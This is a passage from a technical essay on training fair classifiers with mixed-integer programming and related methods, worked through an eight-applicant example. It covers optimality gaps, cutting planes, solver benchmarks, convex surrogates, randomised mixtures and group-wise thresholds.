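### The optimality gap

The optimality gap measures how much remains to be proved:

gap = (incumbent − bound) / incumbent.

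Before branching, the gap was (2 − 1)/2, or 50%. After branching, the lower of the two bounds was 1.29 and the gap was 35%. Rounding that bound up to 2 closed the gap. The incumbent was already optimal when the gap was 50%, so a large gap can mean a poor classifier or just a weak bound, and the gap alone is not enough to tell which.

The gap also depends on how we express the objective. Suppose an incumbent makes 150 errors on 1,000 people and the bound is 120. The gap is 20% if the program minimises errors. If it maximises correct decisions instead, the incumbent has 850 and the bound is 880, so the gap is only 3.5%. The classifier and the proof are the same in both cases, so gaps from different papers are comparable only if the objectives match.

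### Heuristics, warm starts and cutting planes

A good incumbent lets the solver discard branches early, so solvers run heuristics, quick searches with no guarantee, throughout the process. Applying the relaxed threshold properly was a simple example of such a heuristic. The user can also supply a starting incumbent, known as a warm start. This can be a classifier from a local method, provided it satisfies the fairness constraint. The solver then has to improve on it or prove that no better classifier exists.

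Warm starts are particularly useful when a designer wants results for several tolerances. A classifier allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one, so it can be the starting incumbent there. A lower bound proved at a larger ε also holds at a smaller one. For example, the minimum at ε = 0.25 is two errors, so no classifier allowed at ε = 0 can make fewer. The top-six rule is allowed at ε = 0 and makes two errors, so no new search is needed.

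The solver can improve the bound by adding cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that every permitted solution satisfies but the current relaxed solution violates. In the example, any threshold that accepts the applicant with x = 3 must also accept those with x = 4 and x = 5, so z₄ ≥ z₃ and z₅ ≥ z₃. The relaxed solution had z₃ = 1 and z₄ = z₅ = 0.5, which violates both inequalities. Adding them raises the bound from 1 to 5/3. Since the number of errors must be whole, the bound rounds up to two, and the solver no longer needs to branch.

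Solvers derive cuts automatically from the constraints, though they may miss ones that are obvious to someone who knows the problem. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) note in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that nearly all modern techniques, including cuts and heuristics, are meant to reduce the number of subproblems, or nodes. Solvers from around 2001 needed more than 28,000 nodes and 32 hours on a computer of that era to solve one of their test problems. Solvers from 2020, on newer hardware, solved it in under three seconds without branching.

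### Why the strength of a formulation matters more than its size

Instead of waiting for the solver to find cuts, we can write a better program. With a single feature, we know the order in which any threshold accepts people, so we can drop t and the big-M constraints and require

z₈ ≥ z₇ ≥ z₆ ≥ z₅ ≥ z₄ ≥ z₃ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₁.

With whole-number variables, both programs describe exactly the same nine sets of decisions, but their relaxations differ. The new relaxation accepts the top three in full, the next three by two thirds each and the last two not at all. This is a mixture of one third of the top-three rule, which makes one error, and two thirds of the top-six rule, which makes two. The bound is therefore 1/3 + 4/3 = 5/3. (A designer willing to use a randomised classifier could adopt the mixture itself.)

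We can check this bound by hand. Add a third of the difference in acceptances to the error count and collect terms:

errors + (accepted from A − accepted from B)/3 = 4 − ⅔(z₈ + z₇ + z₆) + ⅔(z₅ + z₄ − 2z₃) + (4/3)z₂ + ⅔z₁.

The first bracket is at most 3. The second cannot be negative, because z₅ and z₄ are at least z₃. The last two terms cannot be negative either. The right side is therefore at least 4 − 2 = 2. Demographic parity limits the difference in acceptances to 1, so there must be at least 2 − 1/3 = 5/3 errors. Solvers obtain multipliers like the 1/3 here as a by-product of solving each linear program.

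The example also shows how a fairness constraint makes a problem harder. Without the constraint, the ordering relaxation has a whole-number optimum, the top-three rule, which makes one error. The parity inequality excludes that rule and leaves a fractional optimum between two thresholds. Justin and colleagues observe that fairness constraints typically make learning problems harder because they link the binary variables of everyone in the data. The best convex relaxation is the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing all permitted solutions. Minimising errors over it would give exactly 2 here, but describing it usually takes far too many inequalities.

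A relaxation is strong if its optimum is close to the true one. The ordering formulation is both stronger and smaller than the big-M formulation, with seven linking inequalities instead of 16. More often, strength and small size conflict. Branch and bound solves many linear programs, and a smaller formulation makes each one faster to solve, while a stronger one reduces how many there are. For decision trees, Aghaei and colleagues point out that a formulation by Verwer and Zhang has far fewer variables and constraints than an earlier one by Bertsimas and Dunn but a weaker relaxation. Neither is consistently faster. Aghaei and colleagues' own formulation is larger than Verwer and Zhang's and provably stronger than both. Combined with a method for splitting the program into smaller pieces, it made their approach 31 times faster than the best existing mixed-integer methods.

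At the other extreme, Justin and colleagues describe a program that fits a regression while discarding a few outliers. Its relaxation allows a tiny fraction of every data point to be discarded, so any model can reach a loss of zero. A lower bound of zero is useless, and the program is hard to solve even with a few hundred data points.

The choice of M has a similar effect. If we raise M from 8 to 1,000,000 in the example, the bounds after branching on z₄ fall from 1.375 and 1.29 to about 1.000003. In exact arithmetic, both still round up to 2, but a solver that ignores differences as small as 0.000003 would treat them as 1 and keep branching.

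The ordering trick works only with a single feature. With several features, the order of the scores depends on the coefficients that the program solves for, so linear classifiers usually need big-M constraints.

### What the proof covers

We have proved that no threshold on x makes fewer than two errors on these eight people at ε = 0.25. Change any part of that statement and the answer may change:

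- Model class: a small decision tree could accept x = 3 and everything from 5 upwards. It would make one error and satisfy the same fairness constraint.
- Tolerance: at ε = 0.75 the top-three rule is permitted, and it makes one error.
- Sample: if the applicant with x = 3 had label 0, the top-six rule would make three errors. Accepting only the top applicant would make two and would still be permitted.

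The last case matters most in practice, because a proof of optimality on the training data does not extend to people outside the sample, whose features and labels will be different.

Numerical error also limits the proof. Solvers ordinarily work with rounded numbers and accept constraints that hold within a small tolerance. The incumbent is easy to check by applying the classifier to the data and recounting the errors and acceptance rates, but the bound has no such quick check because it depends on every discarded branch. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a new mode of the open-source solver SCIP that avoids numerical error by solving mixed-integer linear programs exactly, provided their data are rational numbers. For most fairness problems, a recount of the incumbent and a sensible M are probably enough, since the labels contain far larger errors than the arithmetic.

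### When time runs out

A solver that stops early still returns an incumbent, which is the best classifier found so far, and a lower bound on the number of errors. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a paper on selecting features for linear models, contrasts this with heuristic methods, which return a solution without a bound. If the incumbent makes 150 errors per 1,000 people and the bound is 120, more computing can remove at most 30 of those errors, and the designer can decide whether that justifies another day of computing.

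The bound also applies to classifiers found by other methods. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that many standard training algorithms, including gradient methods and greedy tree-building, are heuristics, and that bounds let us assess their results, at least on smaller problems. The local search described earlier stopped at three errors. With a bound of two, its classifier is at most one error from the optimum, which may be all a designer needs to know.

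Solvers often find a good solution long before they can prove it optimal. Hans Mittelmann of Arizona State University has compared many kinds of optimisation software since the 1990s. The recent tests of mixed-integer solvers draw on MIPLIB, a public library of test problems. Mittelmann (2019), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a talk since extended with results up to March 2026, includes a test on 233 problems that have solutions:

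| Solver | Found a permitted solution | Proved optimality |
|---|---|---|
| Average commercial solver | 227 | 180 |
| HiGHS (open source) | 212 | 97 |
| SCIP (open source) | 204 | 77 |
| cuOpt on an H100 graphics processor | 225 | 57 |

The test was designed to measure how quickly solvers find good solutions, so it may understate how many proofs they would complete with more time. Even so, cuOpt found solutions almost as often as the commercial solvers but completed less than a third as many proofs. A designer who only wants a good fair classifier can often stop the solver early, but showing a regulator or a court that no better one exists requires completing the proof, which takes longer.

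### Proving that no classifier meets the constraint

Sometimes no permitted classifier exists. Branch and bound proves this when it has discarded every branch because the branch's relaxation has no solution. Suppose we require equalised odds at ε = 0.25 for the eight applicants, and also require at least one acceptance and one rejection to rule out the trivial answers. In the ordering formulation, the second requirement means z₈ = 1 and z₁ = 0.

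The relaxation has a solution, for instance a half-and-half mixture of accepting six and accepting seven. The solver therefore branches, first on z₂ and then on z₃:

- If z₂ = 1, the ordering forces acceptance of the top seven. The false positive rates are 1 in A and 2/3 in B, a gap of 1/3.
- If z₂ = 0 and z₃ = 1, the classifier accepts the top six. The false positive rates are 0 and 2/3.
- If z₂ = 0 and z₃ = 0, B has a true positive rate of 0. The rate in A is at least 1/3, because z₈ = 1.

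Every case exceeds 0.25, so no threshold satisfies these requirements. The designer must relax the tolerance, add features, or use another kind of classifier. If a local method failed on the same problem, a solution might still exist, because the method might have started in the wrong place.

An error limit works the same way. If we ask for demographic parity at ε = 0.25 with at most one error, the ordering relaxation has no solution, because its minimum is 5/3 errors. In larger programs, we must then find out which requirements conflict, and SCIP 10.0 includes a tool for explaining infeasibility. Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* has a separate comparison for proving that no solution exists.

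### NP-hardness and practical speed

Many of these training problems are NP-hard. Aghaei and colleagues note that finding the best decision tree is NP-hard even without a fairness constraint. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve one. In the worst case, branch and bound has to split on nearly every variable, and the number of branches doubles with each additional variable.

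That statement concerns the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, so it cannot be used to predict how long a particular dataset will take. A strong relaxation can exploit structure in real data, such as a few features that carry most of the information. The model class also matters. With two features, a straight line can divide 1,000 people in at most about a million ways, a tiny part of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable sets of decisions. With ten features, the limit is about 5 × 10²³. For linear classifiers, the number of possibilities grows much faster as features are added than as people are added.

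The hardness of a problem can even be a reason to use an exact method. Němeček and colleagues search for the subgroup that a classifier treats worst, where subgroups are combinations of attributes such as sex, race and age. Earlier work proved that no efficient learning algorithm can perform this kind of audit in general. Němeček and colleagues conclude that a global optimiser is justified, even though its running time may grow exponentially, because a faster method could miss the worst-treated subgroup.

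However, hardness means that nobody can guarantee a running time in advance. Even the order of the constraints can change it. Koch and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of their test problems, which doesn't change the mathematics, and found that the number of nodes varied. It varied about half as much for modern solvers running on a single thread as for solvers from around 2001.

### How much faster solvers have become

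Exact fair classification is practical largely because solvers improved. For each problem, Koch and colleagues compared the best solver from around 2001 with the best from 2020. On the problems both could solve within a day, better algorithms made mixed-integer programming about 50 times faster, or 22% faster each year. Faster hardware contributed another factor of about 20, for a total speedup of roughly 1,000 times.

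That average leaves out the largest gains. Of the 240 problems in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within a day on a modern computer. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds on these problems. Koch and colleagues chose not to give a single speed-up figure for them, because raising the time limit could have made it almost as large as they liked. They also warn that developers tune their solvers on MIPLIB, which may make the newer ones look better than they are, and that a few problems from the 2003 edition remained unsolved.

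Progress was faster before that. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* cites an estimate of a 780,000-fold improvement from software alone between 1991 and 2015, or about 76% a year. The two studies chose their problems differently, which may explain part of the difference.

Recent figures for the commercial solver Gurobi come from its developer's own test problems. Gurobi's *More Speed, More Ways to Solve* reports that version 13.0, released in 2025, is 8.2% faster than its predecessor on mixed-integer problems and 15.9% faster on those that take over 100 seconds. Gurobi (2026) announced version 14.0 in November 2026, and Gurobi's *What's New* reports an average improvement of 26% over 13.0. Together, the two releases average an improvement of about 17% a year, slightly below the long-run rate.

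Independent comparisons no longer include Gurobi, which withdrew from Mittelmann's benchmarks in August 2024. The other two leading commercial solvers, CPLEX and Xpress, had left after a dispute in 2018. The remaining results show how many of the 240 MIPLIB problems each solver finished within two hours:

| Solver | 2023 | Latest results, to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 227 | – |
| COPT (commercial) | 212 | 219 |
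| HiGHS (open source) | 159 | 162 |
| SCIP (open source) | 137 | 136 |

Mittelmann used a different computer for the later run and shuffled the rows and columns, so small changes between runs mean little. The gap between solvers is much larger. In the latest results, the free solver SCIP took about ten times as long on average as the commercial solver COPT, a difference equal to nearly 12 years of progress at 22% a year. A fairness program that fails to finish on a free solver may therefore finish on a commercial one.

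Mixed-integer methods need at least one binary variable per person, and faster solvers have not removed this obstacle, the main one. Justin and colleagues identify it as a major bottleneck for fair learning. They also report that, on the smaller datasets where researchers have compared the approaches, mixed-integer methods produced significantly fairer models than simpler heuristics without compromising accuracy.

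## Relaxations, local solvers and randomised classifiers

Instead of using exact search to solve a non-convex problem, a designer can accept a local optimum, replace the yes-or-no decisions with a convex surrogate, or allow a randomised classifier, which makes many of these problems convex. These methods handle much larger models than branch and bound, but their guarantees are weaker or depend on assumptions that may fail.

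### Local search and restarts

The local search described earlier moves the threshold past one person at a time. Under demographic parity with ε = 0.25, it gets stuck at accepting k = 1 applicant, which gives three errors, although accepting k = 6 gives only two.

Restarting from another point may help. Six values of k satisfy the constraint: 0, 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The search reaches k = 6 from the last four and ends at k = 1 from the other two. A random start therefore fails one time in three, and three independent starts all fail one time in 27. We can calculate this only because we have already tried every threshold. In a larger problem, we don't know what share of starting points leads to the global optimum. Restarts can improve the incumbent, but they don't provide a bound, so if ten of them end at the same classifier, we can't tell whether it is the best one or whether better ones are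 hard to reach.

Replacing the constraint with a penalty lets the search cross the forbidden region, but the search can still get stuck. Suppose it starts at k = 0 and minimises errors + λ × (gap in acceptance rates), moving only if this total falls. Each of the first three acceptances removes one error and adds 0.25 to the gap. If λ is below 4, the search continues to k = 3 and stops there with a gap of 0.75, because the next acceptance adds an error and reduces the gap by only 0.25. If λ is 4 or more, it never leaves k = 0. The search therefore never reaches k = 6, where the penalised objective is lowest for every λ above 4/3.

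### Smooth solvers

For models with many coefficients, the usual way to obtain a useful gradient is to replace the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve, such as the sigmoid σ(αs) = 1/(1 + e^(−αs)), where s is the score and α sets the steepness. Several kinds of solver can then work on the problem:

- Gradient methods with penalties add the smoothed unfairness to the loss and repeatedly take a small step downhill.
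- Interior-point methods add a barrier that rises steeply near the edge of the permitted set, and gradually weaken it.
- Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) solves a series of simpler problems, each with a quadratic objective and linear approximations of the constraints.
- Convex-concave procedures write a constraint as the difference of two convex functions, replace the troublesome one with its tangent, solve the resulting convex problem and repeat.

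On a non-convex problem, all of these can stop at a point that looks optimal locally but is not globally optimal. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* uses a procedure of the last kind to make the groups' scores similar in both average and spread, and proves that it converges to a local minimum. Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, reduce the loss and several fairness gaps together. Their method looks for a point where some weighted average of the gradients is zero, which they note is necessary but not sufficient for optimality.

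The steepness α strongly affects how closely the smoothed gap matches the true gap. If the feature of the eight applicants is scaled to x/8 and the threshold is midway between x = 5 and x = 6, the rule accepts the top three, and the true gap in acceptance rates is 0.75. With α = 1, every sigmoid value is close to 0.5 and the smoothed gap is only 0.08, so this rule would easily meet a limit of 0.25. With α = 50, the smoothed gap is 0.73. However, the gradient of a steep curve depends almost entirely on the people closest to the threshold, here those with x = 5 and x = 6, so the solver cannot detect a better threshold further away.

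Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, state that if the smoothed gap is at most ε and every smoothed decision is within γ of 0 or 1, the true gap is at most ε + γ. This bound is slightly too low. If everyone in one group has a smoothed value of 0.9 and everyone in the other has 0.1, the smoothed gap is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, so the stated bound is 0.9, but the true gap is 1. Allowing for the errors in both groups gives a bound of (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), which is exactly 1 in this case. The difference hardly matters when ε and γ are small. With ε = γ = 0.05, the bound is 0.105 instead of 0.10.

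Their experiments used SQP with a hard constraint that each group's acceptance rate be at least δ times the other's. They trained a neural network on Adult and a linear model on Law School, a dataset for predicting who passes the US bar exam. With an unscaled sigmoid, the trained models fell well short of the required ratio. With a scaling factor of α = 50, the models closely matched it, and they did not find training any harder. Using a penalty instead of the constraint gave less predictable results. On Law School, a larger penalty sometimes produced a less fair model, and on both datasets a designer would have to train repeatedly to find the penalty weight that gives a desired ratio.

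On Adult with δ = 0.8, the network classified 81.4% of the training cases correctly. When Khatti and colleagues added a second constraint, called equal impact, accuracy fell to 75.7%. About 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so predicting this for everyone would be about as accurate. Without a bound, we cannot tell how much of the drop the constraints require and how much comes from the search.

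The strongest argument for local solvers is scale. That network has about 20,000 coefficients and 192 hidden nodes, and the training set has 26,048 people. The usual MILP encoding needs a binary variable for each person at each hidden node, about five million in total, and training would still involve products of unknown weights and unknown node outputs. Anyone can still check the trained classifier's fairness by counting its decisions, so only its optimality remains uncertain.

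### The covariance constraint

A convex surrogate avoids local optima by changing the problem. The best-known example for fairness comes from Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues, who in 2017 proposed limiting the covariance between group membership and the score. Let gᵢ be 1 for people in A and 0 for people in B, let ḡ be the share of people in A, and let S(A) and S(B) be the groups' average scores. Then

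covariance = (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)sᵢ = ḡ(1 − ḡ)(S(A) − S(B)).

Limiting the covariance is therefore the same as limiting the difference between average scores. For a linear classifier, that difference is linear in the coefficients, so the constraint is convex. It needs no binary variables, however many people are in the data.

*Spectral Algorithms* reaches the same constraint by relaxing a MILP. Leave out the margin and write the big-M constraints for person i as sᵢ ≥ −M(1 − zᵢ) and sᵢ ≤ Mzᵢ. Rearranging them gives

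sᵢ/M ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 + sᵢ/M.

Now drop the whole-number condition. Averaging the left inequality over A and the right one over B gives AR(A) ≥ S(A)/M and AR(B) ≤ 1 + S(B)/M. Demographic parity requires AR(A) − AR(B) ≤ ε, so

S(A) − S(B) ≤ M(1 + ε).

The same argument with the groups exchanged gives |S(A) − S(B)| ≤ d, where d = M(1 + ε). (The paper prints d = M(ε − 1), which is negative for any tolerance below 1 and appears to be a slip.) This bound is a valid relaxation because every classifier that satisfies demographic parity also satisfies the bound, but it is extremely weak. In practice, designers tune d and choose a much smaller value. The constraint is then no longer a relaxation, because it may exclude classifiers that satisfy demographic parity.

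For the eight applicants, the average x is 5.75 in A and 3.25 in B. With the score wx − t, the constraint becomes

|2.5w| ≤ d.

The threshold t drops out because it shifts both averages equally. Multiplying w and t by the same positive number doesn't change the decisions. For example, w = 1 with t = 6 accepts the top three, and so does w = 0.01 with t = 0.06, but the left side falls from 2.5 to 0.025. Any positive d therefore permits every threshold rule after rescaling, including this one with its gap of 0.75. Setting d = 0 forces w to be zero, which gives everyone the same score.

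In training, rescaling also affects the loss. Logistic regression, for example, turns scores into probabilities with the sigmoid, and at its optimum these probabilities add up to the number of positive labels, which is four here. The scores w(x − 4.5) achieve this for every w, because the probabilities at x and 9 − x add up to 1. The covariance constraint therefore limits w but leaves the threshold at 4.5. This moves the probabilities towards 0.5, but for every positive d, logistic regression still accepts the top four applicants, with two errors and a gap of 0.5.

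The constraint is more useful with several features, because it can move weight away from those whose averages differ between the groups. It works best when the two groups' scores have the same distribution apart from a shift, because equal averages then imply equal acceptance rates at every threshold, which most fairness constraints do not achieve.

### When a relaxed constraint fails

In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) showed that such failures also occur beyond small examples. They proved that the intercept, which acts as the threshold, drops out of the linear relaxations of Zafar et al. and Donini et al. On a synthetic dataset, shifting a classifier changed its true fairness but not its relaxed fairness.

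They also found that the problem is worse with flexible models. They trained a kernel method, which can draw curved boundaries, on 1,000 points from Adult, and varied the fairness limit and the strength of regularisation, which keeps a model simple. When regularisation was weak, the fairness limit did not affect the true gap. A flexible model can satisfy the relaxed constraint by giving a few people extreme scores. In our example, under the top-three rule with w = 1, lowering the score of the applicant with x = 2 by 10 reduces the average in A by 2.5 and makes the averages equal. That applicant was already rejected, so the true gap remains 0.75.

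Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, gave one dataset where a linear surrogate gives a gap of 0 but the true gap is 0.25, and another where the surrogate gives 0.5 but the true gap is 0. They replaced the linear surrogate with a convex one for the upper limit on the gap and a concave one for the lower limit, which keeps the problem convex. They also derived limits on the surrogates that guarantee the true gap stays within a chosen limit.

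Lohaus and colleagues examined a version of this method by the same three researchers and found its guarantee too conservative. On their synthetic data, no classifier satisfied the surrogate constraints when the permitted gap in each direction was 1.13 or less. A true gap can never exceed 1, so the guarantee covered no useful case. This result is much weaker than an infeasibility proof from branch and bound, because it shows only that the surrogate constraints conflict, and fair classifiers may still exist.

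Zhang and colleagues' paper has a more useful result for deciding when to leave out fairness constraints. They calculate the largest gap in each direction that any classifier could have on a given dataset. Suppose the only feature is a high or low grade, and 51% of men and 48% of women have high grades. No deterministic classifier based on the grade can have a gap above 0.03, so a constraint at ε = 0.05 would be redundant.

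Lohaus and colleagues' own method, SearchFair, minimises the loss plus λ times a convex surrogate, then adjusts λ using the true gap of the resulting classifier rather than relying on the surrogate's value. The classifier favours one group at one end of the λ range and the other group at the other end. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, the true gap changes continuously in between, so a binary search can find a λ where it is zero. One condition is that almost nobody lies exactly on the decision boundary. In a finite sample the gap changes in small jumps, so the search may only get close to zero.

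"Too Relaxed to Be Fair" compares SearchFair with five baselines on six datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, requesting exact fairness each time. SearchFair's unfairness was consistently close to zero. Among the trained baselines, only a non-convex method by Cotter and colleagues was as fair, which supports local methods that work on the true constraint. Models trained with the linear relaxations often remained unfair, especially with the more flexible kernel.

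SearchFair's guarantee does not cover accuracy. On Adult, it and the other methods that achieved demographic parity were close to a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer. Khatti and colleagues' network was about five percentage points more accurate than a constant classifier under their ratio constraint alone. The experiments differed in model, features and strictness, so this only hints that better fair classifiers exist.

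Other researchers have kept the constraint non-convex and used a surrogate that is closer to the true fairness gap. Padh and colleagues use the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid, and show on synthetic data that it follows the true gap more closely than the linear and convex-concave versions. They warn that making the curve steeper improves the match but worsens the gradient. A designer using surrogates must therefore choose between a convex problem that may not match the intended one and a more accurate problem with local optima.

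### Why randomisation makes the problem convex

A randomised classifier avoids this choice. For the eight applicants, the ordering formulation's bound of 5/3 errors is also the expected error of the best randomised threshold rule. In the relaxation, the acceptance values lie between 0 and 1 and fall as x decreases. Any such sequence is a mixture of thresholds in which the probability of accepting only the first k people equals the drop in value after the k-th person. The relaxation therefore describes the randomised threshold rules exactly.

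The best rule is the mixture found earlier, which uses the top-three threshold with probability 1/3 and the top-six threshold otherwise. The expected acceptance rates are 0.75 in A and 0.5 in B, a gap of exactly 0.25. Other tolerances give:

| Tolerance ε | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the best single threshold | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Expected errors of the best mixture | 2 | 5/3 | 4/3 | 1 |

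As the permitted fairness gap widens, the error of a mixture of thresholds falls steadily, whereas the error of a single threshold falls in one jump. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the permitted gap for all fairness measures that are linear in the acceptance probabilities. Each equal reduction in the gap therefore raises the error by at least as much as the one before.

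The four-variable linear program of Hardt and colleagues is an early use of this idea. The top-six rule already has equal true positive rates, but its false positive rates are 0 in A and 2/3 in B. To make this rule satisfy exact equalised odds, the program leaves every decision in B unchanged, keeps the three acceptances in A, and accepts the rejected applicant from A with probability 2/3. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 2/3, and the expected number of errors is 2 + 2/3 = 8/3. Without randomisation, even separate thresholds for each group satisfy exact equalised odds only by accepting everybody or nobody, which makes four errors.

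When the model produces a score, Hardt and colleagues give each group its own threshold. For equal opportunity, one fixed threshold per group is enough if the scores are continuous, because only the true positive rates have to match. Equalised odds also requires matching false positive rates, and a single threshold per group may not achieve both. In that case, they use two thresholds in a group, accepting everyone above the higher one, rejecting everyone below the lower one, and deciding at random for those in between.

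### Reducing fair training to ordinary training

Post-processing only adjusts an existing model. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) extends the idea to training by searching over all mixtures of classifiers from a chosen class, such as linear classifiers or decision trees. Both the error and the linear fairness criteria are averages over the mixture, so the problem is a linear program. It has one variable for every classifier in the class, which is too many to list, so the algorithm generates classifiers as needed.

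It works like a game in which one player sets a penalty for violating each fairness constraint and the other trains the classifier with the lowest total of errors and penalties. For the eight applicants, μ is the penalty added for each person accepted from A and subtracted for each person accepted from B.

1. If μ is below 1/3, the cheapest threshold accepts the top three. It accepts three more people from A than from B, and the tolerance allows only one, so the algorithm raises μ.
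2. If μ is above 1/3, the cheapest threshold accepts the top six. The groups now have equal acceptances, which leaves room to spare, so the algorithm lowers μ.
3. At μ = 1/3, the two thresholds cost the same. Over many rounds, the algorithm picks the top three about a third of the time and the top six about two thirds, which is the optimal mixture.

In each round, the algorithm also computes upper and lower bounds on the value of the game and stops when they are close enough. The gap between them resembles the optimality gap in branch and bound. However, the lower bound is valid only if each training run finds the classifier with the lowest total cost. Agarwal and colleagues assume an oracle, an algorithm that always finds that classifier for any set of costs on the individual decisions.

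Much of the difficulty lies in meeting that assumption. Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard even without fairness constraints, so no known fast algorithm can serve as the oracle for trees in general. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which minimise surrogates of the error. On the eight applicants, logistic regression without charges accepts the top four, although accepting only the top three would make fewer errors. It is still easy to check on the data whether the final mixture is fair, but the optimality guarantee depends on how well these methods approximate the oracle. Using a MILP as the oracle could restore the guarantee, but would require solving one MILP per round.

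The proven bound on the number of rounds is also large. With two groups, a target accuracy of 0.01 and charges that add up to at most 10, the worst case for demographic parity is about 26 million training runs, and the final mixture may still exceed the tolerance by about 0.10. Agarwal and colleagues ran the algorithm at many tolerances on datasets of up to 60,420 people, so the actual number of runs must have been far smaller. On test data from Adult, COMPAS, Law School and a Dutch census, the algorithm generally matched or beat the older methods they tried. Post-processing with Hardt and colleagues' method also removed the disparity, but sometimes made more errors.

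The tolerance also needs to be set carefully, because the reduction compares each group with the whole population. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, warns that in AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, two groups may differ by up to twice the limit the user sets. The difference can reach that maximum when the two groups are the same size. To keep such groups within 0.05 of each other, a designer would set the limit to 0.025.

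A mixture is also awkward to deploy. *FIFA* (2022), a paper on making fairness carry over to new data, notes that the system must store every classifier in the mixture, which is hard with large neural networks. Agarwal and colleagues offer a deterministic alternative that tries a grid of penalty weights and keeps the most suitable single classifier. The grid has one dimension for demographic parity with two groups, but six for equalised odds with four groups, which they consider too many to search. The grid also shares the weakness of penalty methods, because there may be no weight that produces the compromise the designer wants.

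### Ratio criteria

Predictive parity does not fit this scheme because it is not linear in the decisions. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* handles such criteria by splitting the problem. For example, to keep the lowest precision in any group at least τ times the highest, the method divides the possible values of precision into short overlapping intervals and solves one problem for each, requiring every group's precision to lie in that interval. Fixing the limits makes the constraints linear, as in Jiang and Dobriban's later method.

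If η is the error we accept in the ratio rule, the method must solve τ/η subproblems, rounded up, which is 80 for τ = 0.8 and η = 0.01. The best of the 80 solutions makes no more errors than the best classifier that satisfies the original rule, and its lowest precision is at least τ times the highest, minus 0.01. The number of subproblems grows quickly with the number of ratio criteria, and two criteria with the same τ and η need up to 6,400. The guarantee assumes that we can solve each subproblem exactly and know the distribution of the data. In practice the method estimates that distribution from a sample, and errors in the estimate weaken both the fairness and the accuracy guarantees.

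### Group-wise thresholds as the best possible rule

All these results become simpler if the classifier can be any function of the features and we know each person's true probability p of a positive label. Accepting a person adds 1 − p expected false positives and removes p expected false negatives, so the expected number of errors changes by 1 − 2p. Without a fairness constraint, we minimise expected errors by accepting everyone with p above 1/2.

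Now suppose demographic parity requires fewer acceptances from A or more from B. As in the reduction, a charge μ on the gap in acceptance rates raises the cost of accepting someone from A and lowers it for someone from B. If A and B make up shares q and 1 − q of the population, the best rule is

- in A, accept if p > 1/2 + μ/(2q)
- in B, accept if p > 1/2 − μ/(2(1 − q)).

The result is one threshold per group, with the larger shift in the smaller group. Such a classifier is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no rule using the same information can have a lower expected error under the constraint. Zeng and colleagues credit Corbett-Davies and colleagues with showing in 2017 that thresholds for each group are optimal under exact fairness for some criteria. Zeng and colleagues derive explicit formulas for any tolerance under several criteria, including equalised odds. They also cover the case where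 the system may not use group membership when it decides, which matters because the law may forbid treating people differently on that basis alone.

With two groups and a single linear constraint such as demographic parity, finding the right μ takes only a one-dimensional search. The hardness results for linear classifiers and trees don't apply here because they concern the best classifier within a restricted class, whereas here each person's decision depends only on that person's probability and the shared μ, with no coefficients tying the decisions together. The difficulty lies in estimating the probabilities. Hardt and colleagues bound the resulting loss for equalised odds and equal opportunity. If, for each combination of group and label, the share of people above any threshold differs by at most 0.02 between the estimated score and the ideal one, the best fair rule based on the estimate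 has an expected loss at most about 0.057 higher than the best fair rule based on the ideal score.

Randomisation can reduce errors when applicants have the same p. Suppose a designer knows only which group each of the eight applicants belongs to, so p is 0.75 for everyone in A and 0.25 for everyone in B. Under demographic parity at ε = 0.25, a deterministic rule must accept everybody or nobody, and either choice makes four errors. Accepting each person in A with probability 0.25 and nobody in B reduces the expected errors to 3.5. Zeng and colleagues prove that the optimal rule generally needs randomisation when many people can lie exactly on a threshold, as happens with discrete features. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* derives a deterministic threshold rule, but its proof does not account for such ties.

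### Deciding by lot

One objection to a randomised classifier is that it may give different answers to two people with identical applications. A rejected applicant can reasonably ask for a better explanation than chance, and may apply again in the hope of a different result. Randomisation can also seem perverse when it equalises error rates without helping the worse-off group. In the equalised-odds example, the classifier randomises only its decision on an unqualified applicant from group A. Accepting that applicant with probability 2/3 makes the groups' error rates equal but does not help anyone in group B.

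A further technical objection is that the constraint holds only on average. If the institution makes a single draw for all eight applicants, it uses the top-three rule one time in three, and the gap is then 0.75. Separate draws are better, but the gap still exceeds 0.25 in 7 cases out of 27. Chance matters much less in larger groups. If B had 1,000 people with the same acceptance probabilities, separate draws would typically move its acceptance rate by about 1.3 percentage points.

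But a fixed threshold can be just as arbitrary. It may separate two people whose scores differ by less than the error in the data, and if many people share a score, the institution still has to choose among them. The mixture for the eight applicants gives the qualified person in B a two-in-three chance, while the most accurate threshold gives that person none. A lottery also affects only the people on whom the mixed classifiers disagree, here three of the eight.

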